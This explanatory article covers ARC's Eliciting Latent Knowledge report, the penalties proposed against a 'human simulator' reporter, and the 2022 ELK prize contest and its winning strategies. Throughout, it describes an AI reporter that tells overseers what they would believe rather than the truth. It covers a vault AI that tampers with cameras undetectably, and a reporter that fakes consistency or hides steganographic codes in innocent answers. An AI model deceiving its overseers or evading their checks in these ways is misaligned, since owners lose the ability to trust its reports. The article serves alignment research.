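total loss = answer loss + λ × penalty,

where λ is a number that sets how much the penalty counts.

Suppose the penalty is 8 for the human simulator and 5 for the direct translator, and λ is 0.1. If the labels are all correct, both have an answer loss of 0, so their totals are 0.8 and 0.5 and training favours the direct translator. Any positive λ would give the same order. With λ at 0.1, a few bad labels wouldn't change it either. If one label in a million repeats a human mistake, the direct translator's total rises by 0.000001, far less than its lead of 0.3. But if λ is too large, training may select a reporter that has almost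 no penalty because it says "yes" to everything.

The answer loss can't separate the two reporters, because their answers match on every training question. The penalty therefore has to depend on something other than answers, such as how much information the reporter contains or how long it takes to answer.

### Complexity

The human simulator has to contain a whole human picture of the world, including every concept and how the concepts relate. The direct translator only needs a definition of each concept in the predictor's terms, which sounds simpler. Developers could therefore penalize complexity, for instance by adding up the squares of the reporter's parameters, or stop training before the reporter becomes complicated. Christiano and colleagues leave the details open because they think the same counterexample defeats essentially every version.

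The builder can make the difference larger by training a separate reporter for each kind of question. A direct translator that only says where diamonds are needs to define just a few concepts, while a human simulator needs the human's whole picture of the world to answer any question well. Even a trustworthy reporter that answered only one question would be useful, because developers could require a more general reporter to agree with it.

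The breaker responds by making the predictor bigger. The human simulator stays the same size, because its complexity depends only on how complicated a human's picture of the world is, but the direct translator may keep growing. Suppose someone asks how many people are in the room. The translation may be short if the predictor represents the room as solid bodies. It gets longer if the predictor represents molecules, longer again for atoms, and longer still for the fields that make up atoms. Eventually, describing the translation may take more information than describing how a person thinks.

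The authors admit that the physical world is not complicated enough for the layers to continue forever. They think other kinds of mismatch could have the same effect, and that the workings of neural networks at the time were already complicated enough to make a long translation plausible.

A real predictor also needs a good model of people, since people appear in its videos, and a human simulator that reused this model would be even simpler. Christiano had designed his earlier repair with this kind of reuse in mind. He and his co-authors now set that repair aside, because a reporter that can't reuse the predictor's model of people can build its own and may still be simpler than the direct translator.

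### A worked case in the Game of Life

The Game of Life makes the comparison more exact. Under its rules, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Every other cell dies or stays dead.

The imaginary people, who see only counts of live cells, have a table of seven kinds of object. One kind always has five live cells and moves diagonally, and another has 13 and moves in a straight line. They call anything too confusing to classify "active" or "stable". Two objects that collide become active, and an active region emits a five-cell object in 2% of steps.

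To recognise the five-cell object, the direct translator needs the object's pattern of live and dead cells. The pattern fits in a three-by-three square, so it takes nine bits, one per cell. If the people's table and their method of inferring objects from counts take 2,000 bits, the direct translator is far simpler.

A much larger object might have a pattern that fills a square of 1,000 by 1,000 cells. If the pattern has no shorter description, the direct translator needs a million bits to store it. The people may only have to change one number in their table, from 5 live cells to perhaps 500,000, which takes about 16 more bits. The human simulator has grown from 2,000 bits to 2,016 and is now far simpler than the direct translator.

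The time each reporter needs follows the same pattern. The direct translator compares every cell of the object with the predictor's grid, so twice as many cells take twice as long. The human simulator works from the counts people see. Christiano and colleagues assume that people would count larger objects over larger blocks, so the work of explaining those counts grows more slowly than the number of cells.

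They claim only that this could happen. The made-up figures above also depend on the large pattern having no short description. If it were one small pattern repeated many times, the direct translator could store the small pattern with an instruction to repeat it, which would take far fewer bits. The example therefore shows that a complexity penalty can select the wrong reporter, but gives no reason to think the penalty usually would.

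### Computation time

To answer even one simple question, the human simulator has to work out what a person would conclude from the whole video, whereas the direct translator can look up what the predictor has already inferred. Developers could use this difference by penalizing or limiting the time the reporter takes.

This penalty also seems to fail when the predictor is very large. Suppose the predictor has 10 trillion variables and the answer to a question depends on one in every thousand. The direct translator must read 10 billion variables, so a human simulator that could find its answer in a billion steps would be faster.

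But a larger predictor also helps the direct translator. A human simulator has to work backwards from the video to its causes, and it can improve its answers only by taking more time to do this. The direct translator reuses the inference the predictor has already done, and a larger predictor has done more of it. This advantage might grow as fast as the amount of computation that translation requires.

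The breaker replies that the inference needed during training may be easy. If the human simulator could do it perfectly, it would need a fixed amount of computation, and the direct translator would again be slower than the simulator once the predictor was large enough. Perfect inference isn't realistic in general, but the human simulator may never have to solve a problem as hard as deciphering an encrypted message to match the labels. The predictor probably couldn't decipher such a message either, in which case the direct translator couldn't answer correctly.

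For the penalty to work, the builder would need training questions that the predictor has already done most of the computation to answer, and that a person could answer only with a great deal of inference. Reading the predictor's conclusions would also have to be the most efficient way for a reporter to save time. Otherwise, training might produce a faster human simulator.

Christiano and colleagues write that this counterexample "offers much more hope" than the earlier ones. They can't rule out a clever set of questions that makes honesty faster, and they leave the idea open for further research. The idea still fails their standard because they can't show that such questions exist.

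### Depending on the finished video

The predictor produces the video at the end of its calculations, and it must compute the diamond's location before then. A reporter that needs the finished video to locate the diamond therefore looks suspicious.

Developers could let the reporter choose which of the predictor's intermediate results to read, then penalize it for all the computation used to produce them. This is similar to attaching a question-answering section to every layer of a network and preferring the ones attached to early layers. The penalty also has to include the reporter's own computation. Otherwise, a reporter could read only the predictor's inputs, which take no computation to produce, and redo the predictor's computation itself without being penalized.

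Christiano and colleagues describe a way to combine both penalties. A predictor can generate a possible future from a list of random numbers, calculating each event from those numbers and the events before it. The developers give the reporter only the starting situation, the actions and the random numbers, and penalize it for the time it takes. To use a result from late in the calculation, the reporter has to compute everything that leads up to it.

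Suppose a robber steals the diamond ten minutes into an hour-long video and leaves a fake screen in front of the camera. After 50 minutes the screen rips. The direct translator only needs to calculate the first ten minutes to answer that the diamond is gone. The human simulator has to continue, because its answer depends on whether a person watching the whole video would see the screen rip and realise what had happened. It therefore has to do at least five times as much of the predictor's calculation as the direct translator.

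### The robber who tampers first

This penalty rewards a reporter for stopping early, which the breaker can exploit. In a very large predictor, each further step takes so much computation that it's worth searching hard for an argument that already settles the answer. An honest reporter stops when it finds a good argument about where the diamond is, but a dishonest one can also stop when it finds a good argument about what people will believe. People's beliefs are always true in the training data, so either argument gives the right answer, and the dishonest reporter sometimes stops sooner.

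This can go wrong if a careful robber first alters the camera so that it will always show a safe diamond, then steals the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the robber controls the camera, it is clear that nobody watching will believe the diamond is gone, even though it isn't yet clear whether the robber will steal it. The dishonest reporter therefore stops there and says that the diamond is safe, while an honest reporter would have to continue until it knew whether the robber took the diamond.

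The vault's own actions could produce the same sequence. Its search procedure looks for plans that the reporter describes as safe, so it may find this kind of tampering because the reporter would report other kinds. A flaw that seldom appears in ordinary robberies could then affect many of the plans the vault carries out.

The dishonest reporter in this story looks for evidence about both the real diamond and human beliefs, so it isn't a pure human simulator and must contain something like the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues thought this might address the hardest part of the problem, finding any training task for which direct translation is useful.

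They suggested using imitative generalization to extract the translator. People with AI assistants would attempt the same penalized task and search for the information that helped them most. This might include a translation of the predictor's concepts and shortcuts such as stopping once human beliefs are settled. When people later wanted honest answers, they could keep the translation and drop the shortcuts.

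This approach needs penalties strong enough to make a typical bad reporter depend on direct translation, which ARC considered plausible but less than 50% likely. It also needs imitative generalization to find useful shortcuts at least as well as gradient descent does. Human judgement might help with the search, but writing every shortcut in a form that people can use may take more work than building it directly into a network.

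### Working with many predictors

Developers could penalize a reporter for working with many different predictors. The direct translator would probably work only with the predictor it was trained for. It might detect a diamond by checking whether that predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, and this test would produce gibberish in a predictor that used those variables for something else. The human simulator needs only the actions and the video, so it would work with almost any predictor that represented them in the same way.

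Nobody can count all the predictors with which a reporter works, so Christiano and colleagues measure how simple such a predictor can be. Start with the real predictor, p, and use gradient descent to look for a simpler alternative, p′, whose predicted videos still fit the reporter's answers. The penalty on reporter r is

[C(p, r) + |p|²] − [C(p′, r) + |p′|²] + |r|².

C measures how badly the answers fit the videos, as judged by a person. The sums of the squared parameters, |p|², |p′|² and |r|², are rough measures of complexity. The first two terms are large when a much simpler predictor would have done just as well. The last term penalizes the reporter's complexity.

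Suppose all the answers fit, so C is 0 throughout, and the real predictor has a complexity of 1,000. The human simulator has a complexity of 50 and also works with a crude predictor of complexity 10, so its penalty is

1,000 − 10 + 50 = 1,040.

The direct translator has a complexity of 300 and works only with the real predictor, so its penalty is

1,000 − 1,000 + 300 = 300.

The direct translator now wins easily, even though it is six times as complex, because its parameters define human concepts and, in doing so, also describe much of the predictor.

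Two problems could undermine this calculation. The simplest alternative may be a predictor that assigns no probability to anything interesting happening, and its uneventful videos would fit the answers of almost any reporter. The check would therefore need to test whether events have sensible probabilities, as well as whether each answer fits its video. A reporter could also lower its penalty by making p′ hard to find, so the search would have to follow the predictor's training closely instead of starting from scratch.

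### Memorizing the predictor

The breaker proposes a human simulator that contains a copy of the predictor. Before answering a question, the simulator compares a random part of the predictor it is attached to with the copy. If they match, it answers as a person would. Otherwise, it gives a nonsensical answer. A few such checks take very little time and are enough to make the simulator work with only one predictor.

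The copy adds many parameters when the predictor is complex. In the example above, the reporter would have a complexity of 50 + 1,000, and its penalty of 1,050 would be far higher than the direct translator's 300. But if the real predictor has a complexity of only 100, the reporter with the copy has a penalty of 150. An ordinary human simulator has a slightly lower penalty, at 100 − 10 + 50 = 140. Both penalties are lower than that of the direct translator, whose complexity is still 300.

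A predictor can be this simple to describe and still be enormous if it reuses the same few parameters. The Game of Life does this by applying the same three rules to every cell, however large the grid is. A predictor that modelled the world as atoms could do it too, because all atoms obey the same laws. Its huge number of variables would make translation slow and complicated, and its short description would make it easy to copy. This one predictor could therefore defeat the penalties on complexity, time and working with many predictors.

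A good objection to this is that the laws of physics don't specify where the atoms start, and a useful predictor must account for some of them forming people. Its starting conditions would have to include all its information about human psychology, which can hardly have a short description. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this makes the penalty work, because a human simulator also describes how people think. It therefore gets as much credit as the direct translator for describing that part of the predictor, and the direct translator still needs an advantage from describing the rest. They say the question isn't completely settled.

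When the predictor is simple, it may also be possible to shorten the direct translator. Suppose the predictor tracks quarks, the particles inside protons and neutrons. The reporter could store a few facts about diamonds, such as that they are rare, hard and sparkly and come from deep in the earth, instead of the exact arrangement of quarks that makes a diamond. A search would then find the arrangement that fits these facts. A few facts may be enough to identify diamonds, and everything else people know about them could be used to check the result.

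This extends Christiano's earlier attempt to make the honest translation save enough complexity to offset what it adds. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" suggests that, combined with the penalty on working with many predictors, it might give the direct translator a lower total penalty. A serious gap is that a diamond-shaped image on a camera may also fit the stored facts, so the reporter needs some way to exclude definitions based on what people would believe. Gradient descent could search for one, but the report leaves open whether it exists.

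### Inconsistency across inputs

People might also identify a human simulator by comparing its answers in different situations. Christiano had noticed earlier that a small glitch in a false image can change its answer. Either answer may look reasonable alone, but together they suggest that the reporter's answers depend on what people can detect.

The builder could penalize such patterns. To avoid the penalty, a human simulator would have to account for how its answer to one question fits its answers to many others. If the developers choose the comparisons at random, the simulator can't predict which ones they will check, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially. Reporting the truth might then take less computation than keeping false answers consistent.

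Christiano and colleagues compare this to a result in the theory of computation about a weak verifier who questions more powerful provers. A single prover can work out the most convincing thing to say. Two provers who can't communicate find it much harder to lie, because their stories must agree and neither knows what the other has been asked. The verifier can therefore check far more difficult claims, just as a detective can learn more by questioning two suspects in separate rooms. Two such provers who cooperate are much more useful to the verifier than two who compete, as the systems in a debate do.

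### A suspicious correlation

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives an example of one pattern that a penalty could target. A robber will steal the diamond unless the vault stops the theft. Across the situations in the example, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of altering the camera to show a safe diamond, so the video will show a safe diamond about 2% of the time.

Now consider only plans with a certain feature, X. For instance, the vault may keep reading one location in a computer's memory, which corrupts neighbouring locations and is the first step towards taking over the camera. People can see that a plan has this feature, but they don't know what it does. The predictor does represent what it does, so the two give different probabilities:

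- The predictor gives tampering a 49% chance when X is present, and so expects the diamond to look safe about 50% of the time.
- A person gives tampering a 1% chance when X is present, and so expects the diamond to look safe only about 2% of the time.

The direct translator reports the predictor's beliefs, which are a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance that the vault stops the robber. If these events are independent, the chance of both is 0.49 × 0.01, or about 0.5%.

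The human simulator combines the predictor's videos with a person's explanations of them. About half the videos show a safe diamond. A person who sees one thinks that either the vault stopped the robber or someone altered the camera. Each had a 1% chance beforehand, and together they account for a 2% chance of a safe-looking diamond, so each explanation now gets about 50%. Over all the videos, the human simulator therefore gives each event a probability of

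0.5 × 0.5 = 25%.

The person also thinks that both could have happened. The chance of this was 0.01 × 0.01 beforehand, or 0.01%. Dividing by the 2% chance of a safe-looking diamond gives 0.5%, and only half the videos show one, so the chance of both over all the videos is

0.5% × 0.5 = 0.25%.

| Reporter | Tampering | Vault stops the robber | Both, if independent | Both, from its answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
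| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.49% | 0.49% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 6.25% | 0.25% |

Christiano and colleagues give 0.5% as the human simulator's final figure, which matches the chance of both events in a video that already shows a safe diamond. The method they used for the 25% figures also multiplies by 50%, which would give 0.25%, and they don't explain the difference in their footnotes. The difference doesn't affect the argument, because both figures are far below 6.25%.

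In the human simulator's answers, tampering and a successful defence almost never happen together. The correlation between them is about −0.32, compared with 0 for the direct translator. It is negative because people who have one explanation for the video see little need for the other. Nothing in the predictor's model of the vault links the two events in this way.

Developers could look for this by asking the reporter about many situations and recording whether X is present, whether there was tampering, whether the diamond is safe, and whether it looks safe. The human simulator produces a positive correlation rather than a negative one if people expect a safe-looking diamond more often than the predictor does. So the developers would first find out in which direction people are wrong, then penalize the correlation that a human simulator would show.

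The penalty needs some care because the two events might really be linked. For example, the vault may have enough resources to stop the robber or to alter the camera, but not both. The direct translator would then also report a negative correlation, though ARC expects the human simulator's to be stronger whenever people underestimate how often the diamond will look safe.

### Looking consistent

A human simulator could adjust its answers to pass this test. It would start with what a person would conclude, look for correlations that might reveal the simulator, and change the answers to cancel those correlations without changing what the answers imply about the video. It could repeat this until it had removed enough of them.

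Most of this work depends only on the human picture of the world, so it takes no more computation as the predictor grows. But finding out where people are wrong seems to require running the predictor many times. The breaker avoids this by using a model of intermediate size. Suppose the human picture has size N, the intermediate model 2N and the predictor 10¹² × N. The intermediate model is only slightly better than the human one, but the mistakes it finds are probably real. Even if the reporter ran it a million times, the computation would be 2 million × N, or 1/500,000 of what it takes to run the predictor once.

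Such a reporter might even look more consistent than the direct translator. It could add correlations in the opposite direction from the one the developers penalize, while the direct translator can only report what the predictor has worked out. Human beliefs also contain systematic errors, so an honest reporter will sometimes give answers that people consider inconsistent. ARC had very little idea whether this would be fatal to the approach.

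They suspect that some false story will pass any set of consistency checks. If none could, the checks alone would establish the truth, and people don't learn about the world that way. People often have to choose between several consistent stories, and they do so partly by preferring simple explanations that have worked before. The breaker also needs a reporter to be able to find the false story with little computation, and the argument for this is weaker. The intermediate model makes it plausible for one kind of check, but another kind might force a dishonest reporter to do much more computation.

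Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight", which they don't say about any of the other four counterexamples. They think it quite possible that some consistency check would give direct translation a large computational advantage. Such a check would also strengthen the penalty on time, because it would supply hard problems that a human simulator might otherwise never encounter.

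### How much the penalties achieved

At first the authors thought that the core of ELK was to find any loss that prefers the direct translator to the human simulator. Several of their penalties do this in the simplest cases, and by the end of the report they were no longer sure whether there was a fundamental obstacle or only a series of technical problems with particular methods. They thought that nobody had yet found a counterexample that cleanly captured such an obstacle, if one existed.

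ARC's researchers didn't think developers had to choose a single penalty. In practice, developers would train several reporters with different combinations of penalties. The researchers were most excited about a less developed idea, tracing why a reporter's answers are consistent. Christiano put the chance that ELK has a worst-case solution at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

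## How did the 2022 prize contest work, and who won?

Christiano and colleagues had explored only a small fraction of the possible training strategies, so ARC invited anyone interested to play the builder. The contest opened in the first week of January 2022. Holden Karnofsky, who sat on ARC's board, posted *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* on 5 January to urge people to enter. Prizes ranged from $5,000 to $50,000, and an entry didn't have to solve ELK to win one, but only to make the breaker come up with a new counterexample.

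### The rules

To win $5,000, an entrant had to describe a training strategy that handled every counterexample the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had listed so far. The strategy could still fail, as long as ARC had to extend its story about the world to defeat it. The $50,000 prize was for a strategy that ARC hadn't considered and that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. ARC would pay amounts in between for promising ideas it already knew, new counterexamples, and entries that clarified part of the problem.

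The standard could rise during the contest. If several people sent in similar ideas, ARC might publish the idea with credit and a counterexample, which every later entry also had to handle. ARC had already added counterexamples to four earlier proposals, whose inventors received smaller prizes when the contest opened. An idea that could have won $5,000 might therefore win nothing if submitted a few weeks later. People could enter as often as they liked, but several good entries might earn little more than the best one alone.

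ARC acknowledged that the rules weren't fully precise and said it would use its own discretion. It offered to read rough outlines and give replies ranging from "This qualifies" to "This definitely doesn't qualify". A vague idea was acceptable if it came with a counterexample that defeated its whole category. Otherwise, ARC wanted enough detail to know how to implement the idea.

ARC also told entrants that it suspected better data would never be enough and that the loss would have to depend on how the model works inside. It would set a higher standard for strategies that judged only the model's behaviour, though it could imagine a clever one that made the loss very hard to game, perhaps with help from the AI system itself. ARC expected anyone who proposed a regularizer to have at least one concrete case, with all the difficult features on its list, in which the regularizer favoured the direct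 translator.

ARC warned that the breaker would often assume a model does whatever minimizes its loss. For example, a strategy that rewards two reporters for agreeing has to work even if they agree in whatever way is easiest.

The announcement originally said that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) would judge entries until the end of January, and might stop earlier if it received a lot of them. One reader replied that they were hesitant to start because the contest might end before they had anything to submit. ARC moved the deadline to 15 February, and explained in the comments that entries had to arrive before someone checked the inbox on the 16th, usually at about 10 a.m. in California.

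### What was the contest for?

ARC said a major purpose of the contest was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing, so it was willing to pay for ideas it had already thought of. It invited "dumb" questions and promised to try to answer all of them.

Karnofsky wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that the contest existed "mostly to find potential researcher hires for ARC". ARC was worried that good candidates were ruling themselves out because they overestimated how much experience they needed. Karnofsky thought many of them needed only a general technical background and a willingness to keep asking naive questions until they understood the answers.

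This helps explain why ARC offered $5,000 for a strategy it could already break, which would be an expensive way to look for a solution. Someone who can invent such a strategy after reading a dense report, and perhaps see where it fails, has done a small sample of ARC's daily work.

Karnofsky had his own reasons for promoting the contest. He thought that funders and policymakers could do little about AI risk until they knew how hard alignment was, and that theoretical work like ARC's might help them find out. He wanted more people to see such work up close, even if they never intended to do it themselves. He compared this to visiting a charity before recommending it to donors.

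### What every entry had to withstand

ARC listed nine features that made ELK especially hard. An entry had to work in a world that had all of them, or give an argument that some were impossible or couldn't occur together. Six came from the counterexamples in the ELK report:

- Translating the predictor's concepts into human ones can be extremely complicated.
- The human picture of the world is much simpler than the predictor's.
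- Translating even one human concept requires reading a fixed share of an enormous predictor.
- The human simulator can easily reason well enough to match the direct translator's answers in training.
- A model can sometimes tell what people will believe before it can tell what is true.
- The predictor has a very short description, even shorter than that of the human picture.

The remaining three features concern tampering. ARC assumed that some plans involve tampering that the predictor expects but people don't suspect, even with as much help from AI assistants as their budget allows. A strategy therefore can't depend on people having doubts about the dangerous plans.

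ARC also assumed that tampering might be impossible to discover afterwards, whatever the vault did next. Suppose the owners test the vault by telling it to switch off the lights and open the door. If the tampering has disconnected the camera and the actuators from the real building and connected them to a convincing simulation, the owners will see the lights go off and the door open. Any further test will also appear to succeed, because it will take place in the simulation.

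Finally, hidden tampering might have nothing in common with detectable tampering that a person could understand. ARC assumed that the early steps of the hidden tampering are no use for the detectable kind. Developers therefore can't catch it by looking for plans whose early steps would also make an obvious fake possible, such as a video of an elephant on the pedestal. This is the hardest of the tampering features to picture, because a plan to fake the video presumably starts by taking control of the camera, and most ways of doing that would presumably also make it possible to show the elephant. Under ARC's rules, however, a single exception is enough.

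### The first round

ARC judged the entries it received before 14 January in a separate first round. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that 25 people submitted 30 distinct proposals and that ARC awarded $70,000 in prizes.

| Winner | Prize |
|---|---|
| Sam Marks | $20,000 |
| Dmitrii Krasheninnikov | $10,000 |
| "P", who asked to remain anonymous | $10,000 |
| Scott Viteri | $10,000 |
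| Jacob Hilton | $10,000 |
| Jacob Hilton and Holly Mandel | $5,000 |
| Maria Shakhova | $5,000 |

ARC said there were eight winners, but the list has only seven different names, so ARC may have counted Hilton twice. Karnofsky's proposals would have earned $15,000 if his seat on the board hadn't made him ineligible.

### The final results

The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals by the deadline. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, averaging about $7,800, and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000.

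The total almost certainly includes the first round. ARC described it as the result of the whole contest, from January to February, and five of the seven first-round winners are also among the names it published with the final results. If the 32 prizes include the seven in the table, the other 25 averaged $7,200, compared with $10,000 in the first round. The lower average could reflect the rising standard, but ARC also admitted that it had judged the two halves of the contest slightly differently.

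The published names include Carl Shulman, Mary Phuong, James Payor, Thane Ruthenis, Derek Shiller and Oam Patel. Some entries were joint, including those by Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas; Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer; and Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar. The list also includes Abram Demski, who had doubted that people should want to match up two models of the world at all.

The AI Alignment Prize, an earlier contest for alignment research that ran from 2017 to 2019, attracted 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries in its four rounds, according to the online forum LessWrong. ARC received about twice as many entries in six weeks as that contest did in total. The organisers of the earlier prize had found that a lack of prestige and the time needed to run it were holding it back.

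Nobody won $50,000, and no prize was larger than $20,000. ARC was pleased with the number and quality of the entries, and several contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples it hadn't seen before. But most explored approaches ARC had also considered, and the entries were more alike than it had expected.

This overlap is only weak evidence that there are few natural ways to attack ELK and that ARC had already found most of them. All the entrants had started from the same long report, which introduced the problem through ARC's own strategies, and the contest rules told them which directions ARC found promising. People with the same starting point and the same advice might well converge even if better ideas existed elsewhere.

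The results are also weak evidence of an individual entry's value. ARC said it had made many fuzzy judgement calls and no doubt plenty of mistakes, which it didn't have time to correct. It warned that some interesting ideas had failed to meet the conditions, so not winning a prize wasn't a reliable sign that a proposal had little value.

### What it was like to enter

Karnofsky had warned that most people would spend more than half their time trying to understand the rules. He estimated that his own proposals took 20 to 30 hours, some of it while out walking. He had almost no formal technical education, but he had talked to Christiano about AI for years and reviewed a draft of the report. He didn't think his ideas were real progress on alignment. He had wanted to understand the problem well enough to argue about its details, and he thought he had managed that.

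Ajeya Cotra, one of the report's authors, guessed that someone like her would need about ten hours to read it and come up with an initial idea, then another ten to turn the idea into an algorithm with a counterexample. She gave this person about a 50% chance of winning $5,000. That works out to an average of 40 hours of work per prize, or $125 an hour, not counting the chance of a larger prize.

Experienced researchers could be much faster. One spent about five hours getting familiar with the report and then an hour producing a proposal and a counterexample to it, though Christiano had to clarify the result. An ARC staff member suggested treating speed as a rough test of talent. In their view, someone with a technical degree who was new to alignment would be a fairly good fit for the field if they came up with a decent proposal in about 30 hours. They stressed that failing to do so didn't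 show that someone was a poor fit.

Others found it harder. A software engineer with 15 years' experience followed the first part of the report easily but struggled with much of the rest. One participant commented on *ELK First Round Contest Winners* that they had spent a lot of time "fumbling down (what seem to be) blind alleys", but had picked up some basics of modern machine learning.

The contest announcement drew more than a hundred comments. Some people asked why nobody could open the vault at random times and look, or put a chip in the diamond that sent out encrypted signals. One group was confused by the robber, who seemed to be a separate enemy when the report is really about an AI system that fools people. One reader noticed that a sentence in the report about how to be sure of getting the "human simulator" should presumably have said the direct translator, and another questioned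 a footnote about the suspicious correlations. Someone who had been on LessWrong for about a month wrote that an early award had made them want to try harder.

The contest drew some people into the field. One entrant, who had recently moved to Berkeley, persuaded a friend to come and work on ELK there. The friend stayed and later did alignment research at the AI company Anthropic. The entrant guessed that at least 100 people had engaged with ELK, and quite possibly more than 500. He valued having a concrete problem that everyone around him was discussing, but had some sympathy with the complaint that it led people to do less independent thinking about alignment.

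At least one winner, Jacob Hilton, went on to work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). A late 2025 copy of ARC's staff page lists him as a full-time researcher and Christiano as executive director, but MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, describes Hilton as both a researcher and the executive director. Hilton has a PhD in set theory and had worked at OpenAI on RLHF, among other things, so he was already much closer to ARC's work than the hesitant outsiders the contest was meant to encourage.

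## Which kinds of proposal won prizes, and what defeated them?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) needed new counterexamples to defeat the prize-winning entries. *ELK prize results* sorts about 90% of the submissions into families whose members fail in the same way. It lists seven strategies under its prizes and names contributors to six.

| Strategy | Contributors ARC names |
|---|---|
| Make the reporter useful to another AI | Hoagy Cunningham; Gary Dunkerley; Gabor Fuisz; Curtis Huebner; Holden Karnofsky; Victoria Krakovna, Ramana Kumar and Vikrant Varma; Dmitrii Krasheninnikov; James Lucassen; John Maxwell; Edmund Mills; James Payor; Mary Phuong; Andreas Robinson; Stefan Schouten; Carl Shulman; Simon Skade |
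| Penalize abrupt changes in the reporter's answers | Sam Marks |
| Limit how much of the predictor the reporter reads | Bryan Chen; Jacob Hilton; Holden Karnofsky; Thane Ruthenis; Maria Shakhova; Kevin Wang |
| Give the reporter only a short summary of the predictor's state | Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer; "P" |
| Change one of the reporter's answers and trace the effects | Abram Demski |
| Update the reporter step by step as the predictor grows | Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas; Oam Patel; Derek Shiller |
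| Let the predictor use the human model as a subroutine | None named |

Each strategy relies on something that the direct translator should do better than the human simulator, apart from answering the training questions.

### Answers that help another AI

More than half the people in the table worked on the first strategy, which was to train an auxiliary model that uses the reporter's answers for some task, and to reward the reporter if its answers help. When a robber flawlessly replaces the camera feed, an honest "the diamond is gone" reveals something about the predictor's state that nobody could learn from the video, while the human simulator's "the diamond is safe" adds nothing new.

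In the most common version, the auxiliary model estimates the predictor's activations, the numbers its internal units produce as it runs. In others, it forecasts later video, or tries to attack or defend the vault's sensors. It might receive only a few answers from the reporter, or enough to build a complete picture of the world as a person would understand it.

A reward for answers that merely vary with the predictor's state would not work, because a reporter could use that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that fit the video. A reward for answers that are useful to an auxiliary model is harder to earn this way, because a model with limited computation may be unable to unscramble such answers. ARC considered the strategy most plausible when the auxiliary model's computation was limited.

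But a reporter can also hide a coded message to the auxiliary model in innocent-looking answers, which is called steganography. If the reporter has eight ways to phrase "yes", its choice of phrasing can carry three bits. A thousand such answers can carry 3,000 bits about the predictor's activations, while the owners read only "yes".

Developers could restrict the reporter's answers to "yes" or "no", but it could still send a code through its answers to questions that people can't check. Suppose the true answer to such a question is "no" 90% of the time. An honest answer then carries about 0.47 bits on average, because the listener could usually have guessed it. A reporter that uses the two words equally often as code symbols, regardless of the truth, can send a full bit. Such a code is also easy to define. ARC thought channels for these codes were almost always available, so it gave only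 honourable mentions to entries that the codes defeated.

The prize-winning entries tried to keep a reporter from sending messages through its answers. Many stripped out everything in an answer except its meaning, or asked only questions with few possible answers. Many also required answers to be consistent with one another, so that a reporter could not make up each one separately. To send a message, it would have to find an imaginary world that fits the video, satisfies every consistency check and yields answers that encode the message. That could take an enormous amount of computation.

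ARC replied that this might sometimes be easy. What is happening on the far side of the moon has no bearing on the vault, so a reporter could give any description of it without contradicting anything. Developers can exclude questions about the moon, but they can't exclude every question the video leaves open. If a person thinks someone may have tampered with the camera, the video doesn't settle where the robber is standing, what is in the robber's bag, whether the diamond has moved, or even whether tampering has occurred. The owners most need an honest answer to the question about tampering, but the reporter might give whichever answer the code requires.

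Entries won prizes for forcing ARC to assume that a reporter could always find a suitable world efficiently. ARC did not claim that this was true, and called it a substantive additional pessimistic assumption.

### Passing notes between AI systems

*ELK sub note taking in internal rollouts* expands on one entry in this family and tries to answer the steganography objection. Here, the vault's own AI system is the one that has to find the answers useful. While it predicts what a plan would lead to, training periodically makes it write down its current state as notes in words, pictures or video, then continue from those notes.

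Before the system reads its notes back, another model, the Synonymizer, rewrites them. It keeps the meaning but changes the form as freely as possible, which removes any code that depends on phrasing. To teach the system to use words as people do, developers could add written descriptions of future frames to the videos it is learning to predict, so that understanding the descriptions would improve its predictions. The system would also learn to return an uninformative response to irrelevant notes, which partly addresses the problem of the far side of the moon.

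A system could still hide a code in its choice of which facts to mention. The proposal is to train several systems from different starting points and swap their notes. All of them should learn the ordinary meaning of "the diamond is gone", but each should develop a different hidden code, much as two image-compression programs can encode the same picture differently. One system would then be unable to decode another's hidden messages.

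However, training rewards each system for understanding the others' notes, and a shared code would help with that. According to the proposal, the codes would eventually converge, but the swapping should reduce how much the systems can hide. For plans that can't be put into words, the proposal would add a few "free bits" to the notes, which the system could use for whatever it couldn't express. Researchers would then have to decipher only those bits, not an entire network.

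The proposal could also fail if translation into notes loses so much detail that the system becomes far less capable whenever it has to rely on them. Its behaviour with notes would then be weak evidence of how it behaves without them.

### A dispute over the steganography counterexample

One entrant argued in the comments on the results that steganography did not apply to their proposal, which had won an honourable mention and which ARC had put in this family. The proposal reverses the usual direction of training. A model learns to take a question and its correct answer and generate the predictor's internal state, z. To answer a new question Q, developers try each possible answer A and choose the one that maximizes

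P(A | Q, z) ∝ P(A | Q) × P(z | Q, A).

The first factor on the right is how likely the answer was beforehand. The second is how likely the model would be to generate this state given that answer. Suppose "yes, the diamond is there" has a 90% chance beforehand, but the model would generate this state with probability one in a million after "yes" and one in a thousand after "no". The product is 0.0000009 for "yes" and 0.0001 for "no", which is about 110 times larger.

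In this design, people supply the answers used in training, so no reporter can hide a code in them. The entrant also expected an honest generator to be simpler. Given the answer "a diamond", an honest generator produces a state that contains a diamond. A generator based on human beliefs has to work out every situation in which a person would give that answer, including one with a screen in front of the camera. If all the training labels are correct, this extra work doesn't help the generator in training.

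ARC first objected that a dishonest generator could run the human picture of the world forward and fill in the rest of the predictor's state at random. The entrant replied that random filling would predict the state very badly. ARC, it turned out, had been looking at a different submission by the same person. After reading the right one, ARC agreed that it seemed more promising than the versions that steganography defeats, but worried that a single answer gives so little information about an enormous state that the model might barely use it.

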